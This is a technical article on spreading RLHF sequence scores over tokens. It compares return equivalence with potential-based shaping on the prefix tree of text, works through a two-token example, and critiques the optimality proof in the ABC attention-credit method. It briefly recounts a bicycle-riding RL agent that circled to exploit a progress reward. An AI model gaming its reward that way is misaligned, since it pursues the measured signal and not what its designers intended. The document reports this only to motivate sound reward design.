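# Return-equivalent redistribution and potential-based shaping of token rewards in text generation

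## Text generation as a prefix tree, and the two guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns a single number, the sequence score R(x,y). They usually fit these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies with a machine as the annotator. If two items have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the annotator prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons within one prompt cannot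 determine the zero point of the scale. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on average.

The reward model scores a response once, after the last token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model writes). A response may run to several hundred tokens, and a low score does not show which of them were at fault. Many methods therefore spread the score over the tokens, so that each has its own reward. However, a model trained on the new rewards may learn to write something other than what the reward model scores highest. Papers that propose such methods usually address this risk with one of two guarantees. Under return equivalence, the token rewards of every response add up to its score. Under potential-based shaping, every unfinished text is assigned a number, and the reward added for a token is the difference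 between the numbers before and after it. Both guarantees come from general reinforcement learning theory and need some translation before they apply to text.

### The token decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for moving from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

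In text generation, the state is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model. We write s₀ for the prompt and sₜ for the prompt followed by the first t tokens of the response. The step from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ appends the token yₜ, so it is deterministic. An episode ends when the model writes its end-of-text token or reaches the length limit, and the prefix at that point is a finished response.

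Appending a token keeps all the earlier ones, so a prefix contains its own history. Every prefix except the prompt has exactly one predecessor, no two token sequences lead to the same prefix, and no path returns to a prefix it has left. The prefixes of one prompt therefore form a prefix tree, with the prompt as its root and the finished responses as its leaves. In a maze, by contrast, many routes lead to the same square, and a walker can return to a square they have left. The Markov restriction also excludes no policies in text generation, because a policy that depends on the whole past depends only on the current prefix.

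The standard scheme, called the sparse reward, puts the whole sequence score R(x,y) on the last token and zero on all the others. For a response of n tokens with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the return is r₁ + … + rₙ, undiscounted unless stated otherwise, so the sparse reward gives a return of R(x,y).

### Return equivalence

The first guarantee comes from work on delayed rewards in games and artificial tasks. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problems that delayed rewards cause for the two standard ways of estimating how good an action is. Temporal-difference learning updates each estimate from the estimate one step later, and the number of updates it needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning averages complete returns, which vary a great deal. RUDDER redistributes the reward from the end of the episode to the steps responsible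 for it, ideally so that the expected future reward after any step is zero.

Such a redistribution can break the Markov property, because the right reward at one step may depend on what happened at another. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore work with a wider class, sequence-Markov decision processes, in which the transitions and the policy are Markov but the reward need not be. They call two such processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The processes are strictly return-equivalent if, for every policy, each complete sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both. Strict return-equivalence implies return-equivalence, since a policy's expected return is an average over episodes.

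A reward model gives a fixed number for a fixed response, so for deterministic token rewards the expectation drops out of the strict version and what remains is the plain condition

r₁ + … + rₙ = R(x,y) for every response y.

This is what return equivalence means for token rewards. The theorem in *RUDDER* is that return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies, and for text the proof takes three lines:

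1. A policy π writes the response y with a probability π(y|x) in which the rewards play no part.
2. Its expected return is the sum over all responses of π(y|x) · (r₁ + … + rₙ), which by return equivalence is the sum of π(y|x) · R(x,y).
3. Every policy thus has the same expected return under both reward schemes, and whatever maximises the one maximises the other.

The argument proves more than the theorem states. It equates the two schemes for every policy, so it still holds if a network can represent only some of the possible policies, and it preserves the full ranking of policies, including which is best.

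The conclusion does not require exact equality. Suppose the token rewards of every response to a prompt sum to R(x,y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. This offset changes every policy's expected return on that prompt by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow for this, noting that the expected returns of one process may be any strictly increasing function of those of the other. The offset also preserves everything the reward model learned from preference comparisons, because those comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale.

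A token's reward may depend on tokens that come after it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a reward redistribution as a fixed procedure that takes each complete state–action sequence and distributes its return, or the expected return given that sequence, along it. The procedure may use the entire sequence, provided the rewards add up to the amount being distributed. They call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at a step, given the whole sequence, equals its expectation given only the sequence up to and including that step. Their own method satisfies a narrower condition, under which the expected reward depends only on the current state–action pair and the one before it. The theorem about optimal policies needs neither condition, so it covers hindsight rewards, which are token rewards that depend on later tokens.

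Arjona-Medina and colleagues are nonetheless wary of hindsight. They consider three ways of measuring each step's contribution to a predicted return. Two of these, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, attribute a network's output to parts of its input and rely on information from later in the sequence. The resulting rewards may be non-Markov and tend to have high variance, so they prefer the third way, which predicts the final return at every step and uses the change in the prediction as the reward.

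Predictions contain errors, so their changes generally do not add up to the true return. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward at the end. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) does the same with a different scorer. It uses sequence alignment, a technique from bioinformatics, to score each unfinished episode by how well it matches a profile of successful demonstrations, and it rewards each step with the change in that score. These step rewards depend only on the past. A final correction, equal to the original return minus the sum of the step rewards, ensures strict return equivalence however poor the alignment scores are. In text generation, the natural place for this correction is the last token.

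The quality of the scorer affects how fast a policy learns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also common in RLHF, and tested it on 52 Atari games. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and higher without it in 23. The gain was considerable on four games they chose for their delayed rewards. The result over all 52 games is modest, which fits a method designed for delayed rewards.

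### Potential-based shaping

The older guarantee addresses a different problem, which is that the small rewards designers often add for apparent progress can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

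Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of additional reward that no such circling can exploit. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each step from s to the next state s′ the term

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the shaping terms sum to zero over any loop that returns to its starting state, because the rises and falls in potential cancel. The theorem is that the shaped and original processes have the same optimal policies. For text, the potential Φ assigns each prefix a single number regardless of what text follows, so it cannot use hindsight.

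The proof runs through the function Q(s,a), the expected return after action a in state s if the policy acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the reward of the present step and the best value obtainable afterwards:

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket. The result is

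Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward. So the function Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped process, and hence it is that process's own Q-function:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

In any given state the shift is the same for all actions, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for the Q-function of any policy, optimal or not, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. The identity also suggests that a good choice for Φ(s) is the optimal value of s, the expected return from s under the best policy. Every state of the shaped process then has an optimal value of zero, and learning becomes easy. This is close to RUDDER's ideal of zero expected future reward.

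Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, the potential form is necessary for the guarantee, because any other added reward may change which policy is optimal. Text generation does allow further assumptions, since the transitions are fixed and there are no loops to exploit.

### The potential where an episode ends

The theorem comes with a condition that means little in a maze with one exit and a great deal in text. Add up the undiscounted shaping terms over an episode of n steps. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all that is left is

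Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With a discount γ, the remainder is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), so that term is only an offset. It can affect γⁿΦ(sₙ), because its actions determine which final state it reaches.

In a process that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. With a single end state and no discount, the term is the same for every episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the original proof covers only processes with an infinite horizon or a single absorbing state, which the process never leaves. A prefix tree has neither, since every finished response is its own end state.

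Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gave a case where the guarantee fails. One end state has reward 0 and potential 1000, and another has reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the learner does better by entering the state with reward 0. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's shaping term to zero, but the 2017 paper shows that this does not help. The undiscounted sum then stops one step sooner, at Φ(sₙ₋₁) − Φ(s₀), and the potential of the second-to-last state can cause the same distortion.

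Setting the potential itself to zero wherever an episode stops does work. The last step then carries the term −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which cancels the reward added by any earlier rise in the potential or removed by any fall. The shaping terms of every episode then sum to −Φ(s₀), with or without a discount. Grześ applies the condition to any stop, including one forced by a time limit, so a response that reaches the length limit counts as a leaf, just like one that the model ended.

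A zero leaf potential is sufficient but not necessary. Forbes and colleagues derive the more general condition that, at every step, the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current potential must not depend on the action taken. Without discounting, an ordinary potential on prefixes meets this condition whenever all leaves of a prompt have the same potential.

Müller and Kudenko apply this condition in practice. They train a scorer on a vision-language model's preferences between images of a robot at work, then turn the scorer's output into a potential. The potential is zero in every terminal state. In all other states, it is the scorer's output squashed to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplied by 0.9. They argue that errors in the preference labels can then reduce the gain in learning speed but cannot change which policies are optimal. This argument holds only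 if the potential is zero in terminal states. In text generation, developers are tempted to leave out this requirement because they train reward models on finished responses, where the models' output is most trustworthy.

### Totals and steps

Return equivalence constrains only the sum of the rewards in each response, so a response of n tokens has n − 1 free rewards. Potential-based shaping constrains every step, because each added reward must be the difference between two values of one function, and the function's value at a prefix cannot depend on later tokens. It does not fix the sum of a response's rewards unless the condition on the leaves is also imposed.

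The guarantees also compare policies at different points. *RUDDER* defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected return from the start of the episode, and its theorem concerns only that quantity. Under potential-based shaping, the shift Q′ = Q − Φ holds in every state, so the best next tokens stay the same after any prefix. This matters for training algorithms that score a token by the rewards still to come.

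Forbes and colleagues observe that any reward is already a potential difference at every step except the last. The reward at a step equals the return from that step minus the discounted return from the next, so the negative of the remaining return can serve as the potential. This potential depends on the rest of the episode, so it is not a function of the prefix. Still, the observation shows how much a constraint on the form of each step depends on the last step.

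Another difference is that redistribution replaces the delayed reward, whereas shaping keeps it and adds to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can remain exponentially slow when the delayed reward is kept. In one of their tasks, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect the return: the right pair gives an immediate reward of −50 and a final reward of 150. RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than the original form of shaping and two of its variants, each tested with three different potentials. The researchers designed the task to expose this weakness, so the result is evidence that the weakness exists but not of how common it is. Shaping can still cancel most of a final reward through the term −Φ(sₙ₋₁) if the potential has predicted that reward well.

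Authors nevertheless switch readily between the two guarantees, since both preserve the optimal policies and their formulas look alike. In an optimal RUDDER redistribution, the reward at each step is the expected difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original process, which resembles a shaping term with the Q-value as potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues go further and class shaping as a special case of reward redistribution. This is correct when the potential is zero at both ends of the episode, because the shaping terms then sum to zero and leave the return unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that attaching a new initial state and a single new final state always achieves this, which amounts to Grześ's condition together with the removal of the offset.

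Their treatment of the remaining cases is weaker. If the potential is not zero at the ends, they subtract from it the quantity

c = (Φ(s₀) − γⁿΦ(sₙ)) / (1 − γⁿ),

which they call a constant and which does make the terms of one episode sum to zero. But c contains the potential of the last state, so it changes from episode to episode, and no single value serves a process with many end states. Without discounting the denominator is zero and c does not exist. Text generation meets both obstacles at once, since every response has its own leaf and the return is a plain sum. No constant can stand in for the condition on the leaves, and only with that condition in place do the two guarantees coincide on the prefix tree, up to the offset Φ(s₀).

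## Why the two guarantees coincide: a two-token example

A tree with only four responses is small enough to check every claim about the two guarantees by hand. Suppose a language model has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The tree then has seven prefixes: the prompt, the unfinished texts a and b, and the responses aa, ab, ba and bb. The reward model scores the responses 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the best one is ba. A scorer that also accepts unfinished texts gives the prefix scores u:

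| Prefix | prompt | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score u | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At the leaves, u equals the sequence score, but its values at the unfinished texts are deliberately misleading. u(a) is 4, although no response that begins with a scores above 2, and u(b) is only 1, although the best response begins with b. Errors like this are plausible in practice because reward models are trained on finished responses.

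### Adding up along the path

Take any rule that assigns a fixed reward r(s,y) to writing the token y after the prefix s. The reward may depend on everything written so far but not on later tokens, so the argument does not cover hindsight rewards. (Splitting the score equally, for instance, would pay the first a 1 in aa and ½ in ab.) Let r₀(s,y) be the sparse reward for the same step, and let

d(s,y) = r(s,y) − r₀(s,y)

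be the difference between the two. Now set Φ(s₀) = 0 at the prompt and give every other prefix the sum of the differences on the way to it:

Φ(sₜ) = d(s₀,y₁) + d(s₁,y₂) + … + d(sₜ₋₁,yₜ).

Only one token sequence leads to sₜ, so this sum has only one value, and Φ is a function of the prefix. Writing one more token adds one more term. Hence d(sₜ₋₁,yₜ) = Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁), and

r(sₜ₋₁,yₜ) = r₀(sₜ₋₁,yₜ) + Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁).

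The rule we started from is therefore the sparse reward plus a shaping term. At a leaf, the sum runs over the whole response and gives

Φ(sₙ) = (r₁ + … + rₙ) − R(x,y).

The leaf potential is the return minus the sequence score. It is zero at every leaf exactly when the rule is return-equivalent.

Setting Φ(s₀) = 0 is only a convention. A path connects each prefix to the prompt, so any other potential with the same differences equals Φ plus a constant. The standard guarantee instead sets the potential to zero at every leaf and does not fix its value at the prompt, so the return is R(x,y) − Φ(s₀). Under either convention, all leaves have the same potential exactly when the return matches the score up to an offset.

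The redistribution that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call optimal is a good test. It depends on a policy, which here chooses each token with probability ½. The expected score is then 1.5 after a first a and 2.5 after a first b. The redistribution gives the first token this expected score and the second token the actual score minus the expected score, which is 0.5 in aa and ba and −0.5 in ab and bb. Subtracting the sparse reward from the redistributed reward and summing the differences along each path gives a potential of 1.5 at a and 2.5 at b. The potential is zero at all four leaves; at aa, for example, it is 1.5 + (0.5 − 2) = 0.

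Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a Markov reward cannot in general achieve zero expected future reward. Their proof constructs a process in which the number of state–action pairs does not grow from one step to the next. On a prefix tree the number grows at every step, from two to four in this example, so this obstacle does not arise. Their optimal reward also depends on the previous state and action, which the prefix already contains.

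The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose the potential Φ equals u at the prompt, at a and at b, and is zero at the four responses. Adding its differences to the sparse reward gives 4 − 1 = 3 for choosing a first, even though the best response, ba, starts with b. But either second token after a then adds −4, and the returns of aa, ab, ba and bb are 1, 0, 2 and 1. Each return is one less than the response's score because Φ(s₀) is 1, so ba is still the best response.

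Return equivalence thus leaves two numbers free on this tree, Φ(a) and Φ(b). (If hindsight were allowed, there would be four, one for each response.) The usual preference data, which compare complete responses, cannot determine them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much of a reward function unlimited data of various kinds can determine. If annotators compare complete episodes and choose between them exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their choices determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping with zero potential at terminal states and the same potential at all start states, and do not constrain the reward of steps that no episode can reach. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments would determine the reward of every possible step. Human annotators do not follow the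 model exactly, so the result for fragments is optimistic, but better annotators could not overcome the limit for complete episodes. A method that spreads a sequence score over tokens must therefore use something other than comparisons of finished responses to decide how to divide it.

### A form that every token reward has

The derivation used nothing about r except that prefix and token determine it. In particular, r did not have to be related to the score. Suppose a developer ignores the reward model and pays 1 for each token a and nothing for b. Then Φ(a) = 1 and Φ(b) = 0, and the second tokens give

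- Φ(aa) = 1 + (1 − 2) = 0
- Φ(ab) = 1 + (0 − 1) = 0
- Φ(ba) = 0 + (1 − 3) = −2
- Φ(bb) = 0 + (0 − 2) = −2

| Response | Sequence score | Return at 1 per a | Leaf potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ba | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| bb | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The optimum has moved from ba to aa, although the new reward is the sparse reward plus differences of a potential on prefixes. Putting the negative of the score on the last token also gives a reward of this form, with leaf potentials −4, −2, −6 and −4, but it reverses the entire ranking. In text generation, a proof that a token reward has potential form therefore establishes nothing useful by itself, because every token reward fixed by prefix and token has that form. In this example, the tree has six steps and, once Φ(s₀) is set to zero, six potential values to choose, so each assignment of rewards to steps corresponds to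 exactly one potential function.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the general theory. It treats the states of a decision process as the nodes of a graph and the possible transitions as its edges. The gradient of a potential Φ assigns the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the edge from s to s′, and the return along a path corresponds to a line integral. The sum of the shaping terms depends only on the path's two endpoints, as does the work done by a conservative force in physics.

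Jenner and colleagues also go from rewards to potentials by adding up along a shortest path from a start state. With the discount included, and with dₜ for the reward difference at step t, the formula is

Φ(sₜ) = (Φ(s₀) + d₁ + γd₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹dₜ) / γᵗ.

Their proof requires a loop from the start state to itself, so that waiting there can make paths of different lengths equally long. On a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the loop is unnecessary. With γ = 1, the formula reduces to the sum above.

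In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues point out that every reward function is a gradient on graphs where at most one path connects any two states. In their example the states are the integers, and from 0 one path runs up through the positive numbers and another down through the negative ones. (Their stated rule for the moves would also permit jumps from one side to the other, which the argument has to exclude.) An added reward that heavily favours one side may change the optimal policy, even though it is still a gradient. They conclude that potential shaping is often too weak a condition and also require the potential to be bounded. This requirement does not help with text, because every potential on a finite tree is already bounded, and a bound removes the end term γⁿΦ(sₙ) only in endless discounted processes.

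Jenner and colleagues assume endless processes and model a terminal state as a state that loops to itself. Each turn of the loop adds the shaping term γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ), or −(1 − γ)Φ(sₙ). The discounted sum of these terms is −γⁿΦ(sₙ), which exactly cancels the end term. Training on text stops at the leaf, so these later terms never occur and the leaves need separate treatment. Setting the leaf potential to zero removes the end term directly.

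Leaving out the condition would also spoil comparisons between reward functions. Researchers sometimes want a distance measure that treats two rewards as the same if they differ only by potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues offer a way to build one. They show that every reward function on a finite graph splits into a gradient and a unique remainder, and they use the remainder to represent all rewards that differ from one another only by shaping. On a prefix tree whose leaves have no loops, the gradient accounts for the whole reward and the remainder is always zero, so the distance between the reward model's scores and the rule that counts the letter a would be zero. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also uses the potential form to define equivalent token rewards. For the same reason, that definition is a restriction only with the zero terminal values that the paper's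 accompanying theorem assumes.

### How much a non-zero leaf potential matters

Unequal leaf potentials do not always change the optimum. If the sparse reward gains a bonus of 0.5 when the first token is a, the leaf potentials are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the returns are 2.5, 1.5, 3 and 2, and ba is still best. With a bonus of 1.5, aa earns 3.5 and overtakes ba. The optimum changes here once the bonus exceeds 1, and calculating this threshold requires knowing the scores of all the responses.

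Skalse and colleagues show that a changed reward keeps the original optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ on states such that, for each action, the expected value of the changed reward plus γΨ at the next state is at most Ψ at the current state. Equality must hold for the originally optimal actions and no others. With γ = 1, the bonus of 0.5 meets this condition if Ψ(s₀) = 3, Ψ(a) = 2, Ψ(b) = 3 and Ψ is zero at the leaves. Choosing a first gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, while choosing b first gives exactly 3. This class of changes is wider than potential-based shaping, but checking whether a change belongs to it requires knowing which actions were originally optimal, which is what training is meant to find.

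A guarantee that does not depend on the scores needs the stricter condition. Ng and colleagues proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about the transitions. Jenner and colleagues show that knowing the tree does not allow a looser condition. Their theorem applies even when the designer knows which transitions are possible, and requires only that different actions can lead to different successors of the same state, as different tokens do. An addition that preserves the optimal policies for every possible reward must then have the same total along all paths from any given state. On the prefix tree, where there is no reward after the end, this is return equivalence up to an offset.

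The responses aa and bb have the same score, but even the harmless bonus puts aa half a point ahead. This may change which response training leads to if the policy has not yet produced ba, or if the network cannot represent the best policy. Return equivalence also rules out this bonus.

### When two paths meet

The path sum is well defined because each prefix has only one history. Suppose instead that the state recorded only how many a's and b's the text contains, so that ab and ba led to the same state. Let the added reward be 1 for starting with a and 0 for everything else. The added rewards then sum to 1 on the path through a and 0 on the path through b. A potential's value at the shared state would have to exceed its value at the prompt by both 1 and 0, so no potential exists. On the prefix tree, the same bonus has a potential, which is 1 at a, aa and ab, and 0 at the prompt, b, ba and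 bb.

Some added rewards are still differences of a potential after merging. For example, a reward of 1 for each a comes from a potential equal to the number of a's in the text. The merged graph has six steps and six states. Fixing the potential at the start leaves five to choose, so the six rewards must satisfy one condition to come from a potential, which is that the two paths into the shared state have equal sums.

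Jenner and colleagues turn this into a test. They call a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond, and define the curl of a reward on the diamond as the difference between the two returns. The bonus has curl 1 − 0 = 1. Every shaping term has zero curl, so a non-zero value rules out the potential form. Inferring the potential form from zero curl requires a graph in which any two steps from one state can continue to a common state. A prefix tree fails this condition wherever it branches. Its only diamonds consist of the same path taken twice, so every reward has zero curl and the test cannot rule out the potential form for any of them.

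Merging can occur in ordinary text, because many vocabularies can spell the same word with either one token or two. If the states are character strings, both spellings lead to the same state, but a penalty of 0.1 per token sums to −0.1 along one path and −0.2 along the other, so no potential on strings can reproduce it. If the states are token sequences, the two paths end in different states, and the penalty is a difference of potentials. Whether a reward has potential form can therefore depend on what the designer counts as a state.

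Equal returns would also force the sums of reward differences to agree where paths meet. Suppose that two reward schemes, whose rewards depend only on the individual step, agree on the return of every complete episode. If two paths reach the same state and then continue identically, the reward differences add up to zero over each complete episode, and the continuation contributes the same amount to both. The differences must therefore have the same sum along both paths up to the shared state. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for infinite-horizon discounted processes with finitely many states. The returns of all possible episodes determine the reward up to a potential that is zero at start and terminal states, again leaving aside steps that cannot occur. Return equivalence thus implies the potential form in a maze as well, as long as the rewards do not depend on the earlier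 route. The prefix tree is special because the form holds there without assuming equal returns, and because a reward can depend on the entire past and still depend only on the state.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls the underlying property history-injectivity: different histories of the same length always lead to different states. Text written token by token has this property by construction. The position of a robot arm lacks it, because many movements end in the same position. A scheduling program has it if a fixed rule determines which machine receives the next job, but not if the program may fill the slots in any order.

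Siboni uses the property for a different calculation. Algorithms such as PPO learn from text that a slightly older policy generated, and an exact correction would weight each prefix by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. The probability of reaching a state is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that lead to it. If there is only one history, the ratio equals the product of the token-by-token ratios along the prefix, and the logarithm of that product is a path sum like Φ. If several histories lead to the same state, the product can differ between them and equals the true ratio only on average over the histories.

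Siboni's definition compares only histories of equal length, which is enough for probabilities at a fixed step. A path sum also requires histories of different lengths to remain distinct. Prefixes meet this requirement too, because each prefix determines its own length. For the same reason, a known extension of shaping that lets the potential change with time adds nothing on a prefix tree. Another extension lets the potential depend on both the state and the action. A prefix together with a token is the next prefix, so this gives no new functions either, but it can shift the reward by a step. In look-ahead advice, one version of this extension, the reward for an action involves the action after it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues classify this as non-causal, and for tokens it amounts to a hindsight reward that depends on one later token.

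### Tool outputs and chance

Language models increasingly work with tools such as search engines, which insert text into the context, so the next prefix is partly random. Siboni notes that this does not affect history-injectivity as long as the context records what the tool returned. Two different search results give two different prefixes, and the path to each is still unique. The potential therefore still exists, with the inserted text counted as part of the step. But if an agent replaces earlier parts of its context with a summary, two different histories can produce the same summary. The path sum may then have several values unless the state also keeps the deleted text.

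Chance does change the meaning of return equivalence. Suppose the model calls a tool that flips a fair coin, the result appears in the context, and the finished transcript scores 2 whichever way the coin falls. A rule that gives a reward of 3 after heads and 1 after tails has the correct expected return under every policy, since no policy can influence the coin. But its reward differs from the score by 1 in each transcript, and its leaf potentials are 1 and −1. In *RUDDER*'s terms, the rule is return-equivalent but not strictly return-equivalent. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for this kind of change, which shifts reward among the possible outcomes of one action without changing the average reward.

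When the model writes every token itself, each action has only one outcome, so reward cannot be shifted between outcomes. Each token sequence is one response with one score, and a policy that always writes a particular response has that response's return as its expected return. If two reward schemes give every policy the same expected return, they must therefore give every response the same return. The two versions of return equivalence are thus the same condition because appending a token is deterministic, while every token reward has a potential because each token sequence has a unique history. With tools, equality in expectation still preserves the optimal policies, but zero potential at every leaf corresponds to the strict version, in which returns are equal on every transcript, and a developer has to check that transcript by transcript.

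## Sharing the score by attention weights: ABC

Comparisons of finished responses do not determine how to divide a score among tokens, so a method that divides it needs other information. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take that information from inside the reward model. Most reward models are transformers, the type of network that language models use. To compute a score, a transformer gives each token a weight that controls how much the token contributes. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight.

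### From attention to token rewards

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. To update one token's vector, a layer compares that token with the tokens it has access to, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. This operation is called attention. Each layer performs it several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head computes its own weights.

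The reward model computes the score from the vector at the last token. ABC then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the weights that the last layer used to update the last token's vector.
2. It averages them over the heads.
3. It discards the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest, so that the weights α₁, …, αₙ of the response tokens sum to 1.
4. It multiplies each weight by the sequence score, which gives token t the share αₜR(x,y).

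The reward model already computes the attention weights, so ABC needs almost no extra computation. It requires the reward model and the language model to split text into the same tokens. Chan and colleagues chose the last layer as the most relevant to the prediction and left open whether particular heads or other layers would work better.

An attention weight measures how much of a token's information enters the average, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. *SCAR* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on game theory, calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance. Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response receive rewards of the same sign. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC therefore treats the good and bad parts of a response alike if both receive attention.

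They give the reward in two forms. The additive form keeps the sparse reward and adds the shares to it:

reward of token t = αₜR(x,y) + sparse reward of token t.

The shares sum to R(x,y) and the sparse reward contributes R(x,y) again, so the return is 2R(x,y). Doubling every return does not change which response is best, although it does change the balance with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. The mixed form keeps the total constant by means of a setting β between 0 and 1:

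reward of token t = β · αₜR(x,y) + (1 − β) · sparse reward of token t.

The mixed form's return is βR(x,y) + (1 − β)R(x,y) = R(x,y) for any β. Setting β to 0 gives the sparse reward, and setting it to 1 gives attention shares alone. The additive form is twice the mixed form at β = ½.

### The proof of Proposition 3.1

According to Proposition 3.1 in the ABC paper, any policy that is optimal for the additive form is also optimal for the sparse reward. The proof relies on the theorem of Ng and colleagues about potential-based shaping. It proposes the potential

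Φ(sₜ) = R(x,y) · (α₁ + … + αₜ),

which is the final score times the attention accumulated so far. Writing the next token raises this quantity by αₜ₊₁R(x,y), which is the share that ABC pays for it. The proof concludes that ABC is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

A potential, however, must give each prefix one number, whatever text follows. Both factors in this formula depend on the finished response. R(x,y) is the response's score, and the weights come from the vector at its last token. For example, in the four-response tree, ba scores 3 and bb scores 2. Suppose the reward model's attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in ba, and 0.2 and 0.8 in bb.

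| Response | Score | Attention weights | Share of the first token | Share of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| bb | 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The formula gives the prefix b the value 2.7 if the next token is a and 0.4 if it is b, so it does not define a potential, which can depend only on the prefix. Any token reward that depends only on the prefix and the token itself has a potential on the prefix tree, but ABC's hindsight rewards also depend on later tokens, so that result does not cover them.

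One possible defence uses Chan and colleagues' definition of the final score at a prefix, which is the score of the completion that the current policy would write from there. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, this completion is unique, so Φ has only one value at each prefix, but its differences do not match ABC's rewards. If the greedy continuation of b is bb, then Φ(b) is 0.4. At the leaf ba the accumulated attention is 1, so Φ(ba) is 3 and the shaping term for writing a after b is 2.6, whereas ABC gives a reward of 0.3. The values of Φ would also change whenever training changed the policy. For sampled text, Chan and colleagues suggest taking expectations over completions, but that produces a different reward, which no longer sums to the score.

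The proof also omits the condition on the leaves. The accumulated attention is 1 at every leaf, so the proposed potential there equals the sequence score, which differs between responses. The standard guarantee would not apply even to a proper potential with these leaf values.

The conclusion still follows from return equivalence, without any potential. The additive form doubles every policy's expected return and the mixed form leaves it unchanged, so both preserve the ranking of policies. This argument also holds for hindsight rewards.

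It also covers β = 1, which Chan and colleagues exclude. They reason that multiplying the sparse reward by a positive constant preserves the optimum, so the proposition still applies to the mixed form as long as β is below 1. At β = 1 no sparse reward remains, and their appendix states that the proposition would not hold. But its conclusion does hold, as ba has a return of 2.7 + 0.3 = 3 and bb has a return of 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.

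This result depends on the rescaling in step 3, which the paper mentions only in a footnote. Without rescaling, the shares would sum to the score times the fraction of attention that falls on the response. For example, if half of the attention in ba fell on the prompt and none did in bb, then at β = 1 the return of ba would be 1.5 and that of bb would be 2.

*SCAR* repeats the claim that ABC preserves optimality through potential-based shaping. The difference between such shaping and return equivalence matters in practice, because return equivalence alone does not guarantee that the best next token after each prefix stays the best.

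### Why earlier rewards cannot be dropped

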